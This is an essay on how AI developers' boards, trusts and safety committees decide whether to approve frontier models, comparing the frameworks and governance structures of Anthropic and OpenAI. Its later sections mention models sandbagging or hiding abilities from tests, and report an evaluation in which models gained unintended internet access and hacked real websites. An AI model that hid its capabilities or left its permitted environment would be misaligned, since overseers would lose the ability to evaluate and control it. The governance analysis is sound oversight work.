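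The exception for competitors also changed, and Anthropic can now use it far more easily than in 2023. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, made comparison with rivals a regular part of the company's risk analysis and required approval from the board and the trust when the comparison matters enough.

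In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust a stronger role. The trustees can now request an external review of a Risk Report. They must approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic only consults the board about them. The trustees also receive regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards.

The directors have had a lot of text to approve, with versions 3.0 to 3.4 taking effect within about 19 weeks. Two of the four revisions after 3.0 changed the threshold for automated research. Under the July wording, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without the company crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue. That reasoning is defensible, but it means a model that has transformed the company's research could fall below the threshold. A director would have had to notice this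 in an update that also changed who receives unredacted reports and corrected typing errors.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's rules leave approvals to management but let directors intervene. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had a technical team send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) later, in May 2024.

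Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's advisory group first reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert attempts to break the model or laboratory studies. If the model is over a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

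Management appoints the group's chair, who makes the group's final decisions when they are needed. Management then decides whether to follow the group's recommendation, and it can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These rules keep responsibility clear and decisions fast, but they also mean that nobody outside management has to agree to anything between the first test and the release.

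The SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can demand more. But the framework does not set a point at which a decision must go to the committee, and management does not have to wait for the committee's answer. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. If the committee has to ask for the two reports on a model, it must already know there is a reason to ask.

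The two companies differ most in how they handle arguments about rivals. At Anthropic, such an argument could require the consent of both the board and the trustees. OpenAI can relax its safeguards after a competitor's release without a vote by any director, as long as it meets the conditions in its framework. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

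OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds no new decision-maker for releases and refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details. Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The company must also record why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A committee that read those records would know what to watch for after a release.

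| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Same as the Preparedness Framework |
| What directors do | Receive decisions and reports; approve the Risk Report, as must the LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role | SSC can review decisions and demand information; board can reverse them | OpenAI Ireland's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
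| Who controls changes | Board approves, after consulting the LTBT | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Legal staff run the process; the SSC and OpenAI Ireland's board see material updates |
| Internal deployment | Covered if a model significantly raises the risk from misalignment or automated research | Covered for agents that substantially advance the frontier; Critical models need safeguards during development | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |

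None of the three documents routinely requires a board vote before internal deployment. Anthropic's comes closest to covering internal deployment fully, because it requires Risk Reports to include any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### The temptation not to declare a crossing

If a board vote depends on a threshold, somebody has to declare that a model has crossed it. Under the pause commitment in Anthropic's earlier policy, that declaration could lead to very costly work or even a halt. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare crossings, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy.

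Results near a threshold support more than one interpretation, and even honest staff may find an interpretation less persuasive if they know it will hold up their colleagues for months.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic's new policy removed that threshold. This does not prove that staff biased the finding, and Anthropic also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. But a director who saw only the finding could not have known whether staff had judged a close case honestly or chosen the convenient answer.

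OpenAI did declare a possible crossing, although its framework called for a halt at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from results gathered over a few days, and it confirmed the crossing on 1 September. A company can evidently resist the temptation to avoid such a declaration, but this is one case, and it came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in had drawn attention to OpenAI's models. Announcing that a model has unprecedented abilities can also help to sell it.

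The Astra case also showed a weakness in approving rules well in advance. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August, nearly two weeks after the first announcement, that the company was still preparing the next version.

A board meeting disrupts a company much less than a pause does, so executives have little reason to avoid a vote unless they think they might lose it. But if directors almost always approve, there is little reason to ask them. The vote becomes more useful as a refusal becomes more likely, but executives also become more tempted to avoid it, so making the vote painless doesn't solve the problem.

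One remedy is to tie the vote to an event that staff can't easily dispute. For instance, Anthropic's Risk Reports are due on a regular schedule, and its promise of sabotage reports depended on how a new model compared with an earlier one. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A board could vote on that documentation whether or not anyone thought the model had crossed a threshold.

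Companies can also put the burden of proof on whoever says that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model hadn't reached one, and OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. As models improve, staff will be able to rule out less, and more models will go to the board. The directors should also see any finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, along with the evidence and any dissent, because a mistaken finding would deprive them of their vote.

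### What a sign-off rule would have to settle

Williams and Freund propose board sign-off in a single sentence, as one example of a promise Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did. Another of their examples is a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. They left open the details that would determine how much a sign-off rule restrained the company.

The most important choice is how capable a model must be before the board has to vote on it. Williams and Freund call Anthropic's existing definition of a "highly capable" model a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible cause. If board votes started at that level, they might come after most of the dangerous decisions. A much lower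 threshold would be the ability to significantly help people with undergraduate science training make known biological weapons. Anthropic already maintains protections for that level, so a vote requirement set there would probably cover each new flagship model.

The rule would also have to cover extensive internal use, or a model could do the company's research for months before the directors voted on it.

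Approval should probably expire, too, because directors approve a model with particular safeguards and assumptions about how people will use it, and these can change. OpenAI already has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model might fail, and a sign-off rule could require a new vote when one of those conditions occurs.

Finally, the directors would need control over changes to the rule. Anthropic's directors already have that control. At OpenAI, management could delete a sign-off rule from the Preparedness Framework by its usual procedure, and the directors would have to notice and reverse the change to regain their vote.

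## Who sits on the deciding body and what power it has

Even a carefully written sign-off rule achieves little if the people who must sign cannot refuse or never would. At OpenAI, the SSC is the body that most plausibly has a veto. Anthropic relies mainly on its board, and the LTBT appoints most of the directors. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have ordinary boards, and founders hold most of the shareholder votes at all of them except Microsoft.

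### What a body needs in order to refuse

The deciding body needs a legal right to stop an action it objects to, because if it can only recommend a delay, whoever receives the recommendation still makes the decision.

Members of the deciding body should have nothing to gain from approving a more capable model. Owning shares in the developer is the obvious conflict of interest, but a director may also run a business that depends on the developer's products, and a chief executive who sits on the body is reviewing management's own proposal.

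Some members must understand the evidence well enough to notice what is missing from it. Suppose a report gives a model's success rate at building cyberattacks but omits that testers gave the model only an hour per attempt. A director with a background in machine learning would probably ask about the time limit. Without such a director, the body would depend on staff to mention it.

Those staff should work for the deciding body, and so should its lawyer. Part-time members can't check an evaluation themselves, and the company's lawyer is badly placed to advise them on whether they can stop the company.

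Members also need to be hard to remove, since a veto is of little use to someone who can be removed for using it, but how hard is disputed. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, warn that guardians whom investors can't remove may wreck the mission they are guarding. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors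 and gave the licensee permanent rights, the outcome they had set out to avoid.

Fried and Reiter draw on only three companies (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), so the pattern may not hold. But a refusal can last only if investors, employees and customers tolerate it, and people who can't lose their seats may misjudge how much those groups will accept. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would protect a member who blocks a release without keeping the same people in place for decades.

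### From an advisory panel to a committee that can delay

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, six months after dismissing and reinstating Sam Altman, the chief executive. The committee had four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders, among them the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. This version of the committee probably knew more about OpenAI's models than any later one, because the people in charge of the safety work sat on it, but those people were also reviewing their own work.

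After the review, OpenAI rebuilt the committee, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the staff members were no longer on it. The committee could now, "along with the full board", delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording does not make clear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

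OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve an integrated safety framework with success criteria for launches, but the Preparedness Framework the company issued seven months later put management in charge of changes to the document.

### What California and Delaware obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain lists.

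The most important power over a release decision belongs to the SSC, which may require the PBC to reduce a model's risks, including by halting its release. The SSC also has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can observe the board's meetings. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or weaken the Foundation's rights. The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, including a change of control.

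OpenAI's agreements with two states' attorneys general made the safety committee's powers harder to remove. In 2024 the committee had those powers because OpenAI's board had granted them, and the board could have quickly withdrawn them. To remove them now, OpenAI would have to persuade the attorneys general or break its promise to them. Kolter played down this difference, telling O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had.

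The rule that PBC directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters is harder to assess. It stops a director from arguing that a delay would cost too much revenue, but a director could still argue that humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches the most powerful systems before a less careful rival, and that OpenAI needs the revenue to do so. A director who sincerely held that view could vote for nearly every release. The rule would constrain directors more if they had to write down their reasons, because an argument about revenue is easier to recognise on paper.

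Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the committee's approval right extends. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has published neither the contract containing that right nor the board resolution defining the committee's authority, and has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee's general remit covers both development and deployment, but its explicit power to halt mentions only releases. Whether the SSC could also stop a large training run or internal use of a new model may depend on the wording of the unpublished documents.

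Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since before the restructuring, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

### Two boards with almost the same members

The Foundation controls the PBC, but until September 2026 the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Altman sat on both. A director could vote for a launch plan on the PBC's board and then have to decide on the Foundation's board whether to stop it. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps deliver it.

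When O'Brien wrote about the SSC after the restructuring, its three members other than Kolter also sat on the PBC's board.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Not For Private Gain says these ties may create conflicts of interest. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so by a narrow definition all the others are independent.

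The Foundation also has a financial stake in the PBC, worth close to $200 billion. If a halted release cut the PBC's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on medical research or on preparing society for AI. Its directors would not lose money themselves, and a charity may reasonably accept such a loss for its mission. But the directors would still have to justify the loss to the colleagues who run the grant programmes.

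The attorneys general had foreseen part of the problem and gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have a second director, besides the chair of the SSC, who sits only on the Foundation's board. In September, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC and become a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. An observer is not a director, so his appointment appears to meet the condition, although the announcement doesn't say he was appointed for that reason.

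Christiano brings the committee technical knowledge that few directors have. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests, and he advises the US government's centre for testing frontier models. In that role, he will withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In late 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's LTBT, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

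If nobody else has joined or left since O'Brien's account, the SSC now has five members. Only Kolter and Christiano don't sit on the PBC's board, and they can't win a vote of the whole committee without the support of at least one of the other three.

### Part-time members and borrowed staff

All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but the group could not identify anyone hired to oversee the PBC. The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a contract that is not public. The group also wants to know whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

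Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode, had raised the point a year earlier. He told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin is one of the five people who signed the Not For Private Gain report, so his criticism and the report's are not independent.

OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation's job differently. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". His answer about research is reasonable, since the Foundation doesn't need a second laboratory. But the Foundation also has to decide whether the PBC has ensured safety, which makes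 his description of it less convincing.

OpenAI promised in its 2024 update that the committee would get briefings from management and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. It had earlier said it would retain outside specialists to support the committee's work. These people may be excellent and candid, but the staff answer to management, and the company, not the committee, was to retain the specialists. Two or three analysts who reported to Kolter, with the right to see raw test results and repeat a test, would cost OpenAI almost nothing and would make the committee much less dependent on what management chose to tell it.

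The members' positions are also less secure than the committee's powers. A board can ordinarily change the membership of its own committees, and none of the terms that Not For Private Gain lists protects a member of the SSC from removal. Kolter has some informal protection because, according to O'Brien, the state's agreement mentions only Kolter and Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, by name, so the state would notice if Kolter left.

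Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### How Anthropic's trust reaches a decision

Anthropic's safeguard is one step further from the decision. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of these directors was to grow gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), depending on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In late 2023 the trust chose one of the five directors.

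Except where a Risk Report needs its approval, the trust can't stop a model directly. If the trustees think a release is too dangerous, they can advise against it. If management goes ahead anyway, the trustees need a majority of the board to overrule management. If the directors they elected won't vote to do so, the trustees can replace those directors and try again. The directors they elect don't take orders from the trust and have the same duties as the rest of the board.

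The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap so in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the company's 2026 filing. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, as he recalled in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen there. Her view looks stronger now that the trust elects most of the board, because a board can dismiss a chief executive.

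Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than anyone at OpenAI's Foundation. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, it said that trustees own no shares, receive no part of the profits and are paid only for their time. They choose their own successors, in consultation with the company.

The trustees have less technical knowledge. Bernanke joined Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, later listed only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as trustees. He thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented, but the danger of losing control of AI systems was much less so. CNA has since reported that a former Harvard science dean was appointed, which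 would make four trustees out of an intended five. A scientist can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but experience like Christiano's is now at OpenAI.

Anthropic's board has a similar gap. Its safety and risk committee has two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). They are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan is presumably used to deciding whether trial data justify selling a product that could hurt people, which is closer to this job than most directors' experience. But the director who knows most about Anthropic's models is almost certainly Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whose decisions the others are supposed to check.

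### A majority that depended on one seat

In April 2026, when the trust appointed Narasimhan, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Less than six weeks later Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, stepped down.

That left six directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous study of the company's charter, the trust had chosen three of them: Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Common stockholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The seventh seat, which belonged to the trust, was still empty on 7 October.

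Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So if the three directors from the trust had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. Running the company probably would not have counted as a conflict, since the charter gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, though someone could have argued otherwise. One resignation had in practice turned the trust's majority into a minority, and the trustees had left it that way for more than four months.

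It was hard to establish which of Anthropic's directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic had not said that the trust appointed Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that it had. Kingston thought the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's choice.

A small change to the charter would fix the problem with vacancies. The trust's remaining directors could share the vote of any empty trust seat, which would preserve their majority while the trustees looked for a replacement. A stricter version would give the trustees 60 days to fill the seat.

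### Who can overrule the trust

Stockholders have always had some way to get rid of the LTBT. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end it and remove the directors it had appointed, according to Gioino. Fried saw this as the best feature of the design, because trustees who know they can be removed will influence the company's direction without pushing too far. But investors could also use this power to remove the trust for making the kind of refusal it was created to make.

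Outsiders could not tell how large a supermajority was needed. According to loops, the charter had no supermajority provision, so it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. The charter did require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

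Four days later the company filed to go public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board's authorised seats. A company owned by the seven founders receives a single share of a new class, Class F. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose.

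Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them control it, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic's stock has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, after an offering priced at $83 a share, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*. Public investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so he and the other founders have far more votes than their ownership stakes alone would give them.

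This protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases. If management holds back a model for six months and the share price falls by a third, hedge funds cannot replace the board.

The change does much less to protect the trust from management. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and read the whole filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, which votes only on certain matters. By his reading, the power to overrule the trustees has passed from outside investors to the people who run the company and work there. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust exists to check.

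The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of them, counting some stock options. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, but that would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

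Employees are a reasonable group to ask about removing the trust. Some of them have read the unredacted Risk Reports and know more about the models than any outside investor could. Getting four founders and a large number of employees to oppose the trust would also be harder than getting one chief executive to. But most employees own shares too, and a vote to remove the trust would probably come up only after the trust had blocked something they had spent a year building.

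Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some listing rules, including the requirement for a nominating committee made up of independent directors. The Standard reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She can therefore help pick candidates for the board that oversees her and her brother, though the trust makes its own choices for the seats it fills.

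Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, although he considers it suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety.

### Boards that a founder can replace

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft have no trust or nonprofit above their boards. Their directors can assign oversight of catastrophic risk to an audit committee or any other committee, and that committee can have its own experts, staff and lawyer. But it has only the powers the board delegates to it, and whoever elects the board can take them away.

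Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long controlled Alphabet together in the same way, though neither runs it day to day. SpaceX went public in 2026 with power concentrated in Elon Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times. If a committee at Meta or SpaceX refused to release a model that the chief executive wanted to release, he could replace its members at the next election, if not sooner.

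Other stockholders can do little more than complain. According to The Straits Times, activist investors tried for years to raise child safety as an issue at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety. The activists had been right that the risk was serious, but that made no difference because Zuckerberg could defeat any proposal he disliked.

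Anthropic's founders have a similar majority, but they have to agree among themselves to use it, and they can't use it to fill the seats that the trust fills. An Anthropic board that refused Amodei could keep refusing him for as long as the trust existed. He could lose his job and remain a director, because four founders are enough to re-elect him.

At Microsoft, each share has one vote and no founder controls the company, so the directors could dismiss the chief executive and expect the decision to stand. The stockholders who elect them are mostly large funds with a financial interest in the next product, and a director who kept blocking releases would eventually have to convince them. Pressure from these funds is a weaker threat to a director than a founder's voting majority, but nobody in the governance structure has the job of countering it.

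### Directors whom the chief executive helped to choose

According to Gioino, Altman selected OpenAI's current board. If that is right, one could argue that the rest of the structure hardly matters. Every power in the agreements with California and Delaware needs a majority willing to use it, and directors who owe their seats to the chief executive, and presumably like and trust him, will tend to interpret ambiguous test results as he does. Fried expects something similar in the short run, and told Gioino that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy".

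The argument holds in ordinary cases but goes too far as a general rule. Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, so a committee of that same board has used its power at least mildly. Loyalty also tends to weaken when the evidence is frightening and the director's own name will be on the decision. The company's structure then determines what a director who has changed their mind can do. At OpenAI they have a legal power to use, but at SpaceX they can only resign or speak out.

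Independence isn't enough without the other strengths either. OpenAI's directors were independent enough to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had a clear legal right to do so, but he returned within five days.

Fried thinks people should judge these arrangements over decades, because directors die, retire and fall out. On that view, the current members matter less than who chooses their successors. Anthropic's chief executive is two steps removed from most of that choice, because trustees choose new trustees, with some say from the company, and the trustees then choose directors. At OpenAI, Altman is a voting member of the Foundation's board, which appoints every director of the PBC.

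OpenAI could reduce his influence over the most important decisions without replacing anyone. It could require the consent of at least one director who sits only on the Foundation's board before releasing any model at the Critical level. Kolter and Christiano could then block a model if both refused consent, and they would no longer need the vote of a colleague who also sits on the board of the company that wants to release it.

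## Putting the evidence to the board and deciding on it

Directors who can block a model still have to decide whether to do so, usually after reading a paper that management's staff wrote. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Directors have to rely on what the report's writers included and on whoever checked their work.

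### What the board paper should contain

The paper should begin by stating exactly what management wants to do. Otherwise, directors who vote to approve "the model" may later learn that they approved both internal use and a public release.

Anthropic's policy offers a reasonable outline for the rest. A Risk Report must cover the ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the test results relevant to each, the safeguards in place and the absolute risk that remains. It must explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report.

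A company can follow this outline and still present weak evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's report and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence, including its own tests, that emerged after the model's release and would not have been available to directors deciding in February.

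For each test, directors need to know how hard staff tried to bring out the model's best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A determined attacker would use both, so a model that does badly without them might still be dangerous. The board paper should also give the score that would have counted as crossing the threshold and when staff chose it.

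Tests can also become too easy. By August 2026, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detected gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If two models each answer 99% of the questions correctly, directors can't tell from the scores which is more dangerous.

Jonas Schuett of GovAI, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), gives other reasons to doubt a reassuring test result. The company may never have tested for the relevant ability, or the model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. A sufficiently capable model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

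The section on safeguards should say who tried to break them, how long they had, what they knew about the defences and how many succeeded. Anthropic summed up its tests of the cyber safeguards on two of its 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by calling the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. That might mean two of forty specialists got through in a fortnight, or that four people tried for an afternoon and one came close. Directors could reasonably reach different decisions in those two cases.

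Directors should also learn where the safeguards are switched off, because even a filter that performs well in tests gives no protection on traffic that bypasses it. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, did not cover the 133 million contractor chats reported in The Next Web's headline.

The paper then has to estimate the residual risk. In April 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. These labels show directors that the estimate has risen,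 but one director may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. If the paper gave a numerical range and the reasoning behind it, they could at least find out whether they agree.

Directors should also be able to see which claims the rest of the case depends on. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. Mowshowitz thought this claim was probably true for now but doubted that the company would notice if its models misbehaved. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review after events at OpenAI. A board paper that relies on monitoring should therefore list what the monitoring has missed.

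Staff who disagree with the paper should be able to put their case to the board in their own words. When management summarizes their objections, "this test can't detect the thing we're worried about" can easily become "some colleagues suggested further testing". Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team that looks for ways its safety methods could fail. In 2025 the team wrote a critique of a pilot risk report, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the critique along with the report. Directors should get such a critique at the same time as the paper.

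The August 2026 report also contained a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised one of the same concerns as Mowshowitz. Directors may find such a review useful, but they can't treat it as independent when deciding how far to trust Anthropic's models.

The paper should end by listing what would reverse the decision, such as a published method that reliably defeats the safeguards or an incident in which the model leaves its permitted environment. Someone should be assigned to watch for each of these, and if one occurs, a restriction should take effect at once, before the board can meet.

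### What a clean test result shows

Suppose that, before testing, staff put the chance that a new model is over a threshold at 20%. The test flags 80% of the models that are over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that are under it. This model's result is clean. To see what that shows, imagine 1,000 models like it:

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | 160 | 40 | 200 |
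| Under the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 models with clean results, 40 are over the threshold, so this one has about a 5.3% chance of being over it. The test has reduced the original chance by nearly three quarters. But a board that reads "the model did not cross the threshold" will probably not realize that the statement has a 1 in 19 chance of being false.

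The answer depends heavily on the share of dangerous models the test would catch and the chance that this model was dangerous before testing, which are the two numbers staff know least well. If careless testing would have caught only half of dangerous models, the chance that this one is dangerous despite a clean result is 12%. If the test is as good as staff think but the chance beforehand was 50%, a clean result leaves an 18% chance. The chance beforehand should rise as models become more capable, so a clean result on the same test is less reassuring with each generation.

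If a second test is as accurate as the first and also comes back clean, the chance falls to about 1.2%, assuming the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. But if the model hid its ability from the first test, it may well hide it from a similar one, and the second result then adds almost nothing. Directors should therefore ask for a different kind of test. If the first was a set of automated questions, for example, the second could be a laboratory study with real users.

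A flagged result is also less certain than it looks, because 80 of the 240 flagged models are under the threshold. Executives who complain of a false alarm will therefore be right a third of the time.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

In many companies, an internal audit team checks what management tells the board. The team examines how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett argues that frontier developers need such a team because executives may tell part-time directors what they think the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer would estimate the risk for the board, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that estimate.

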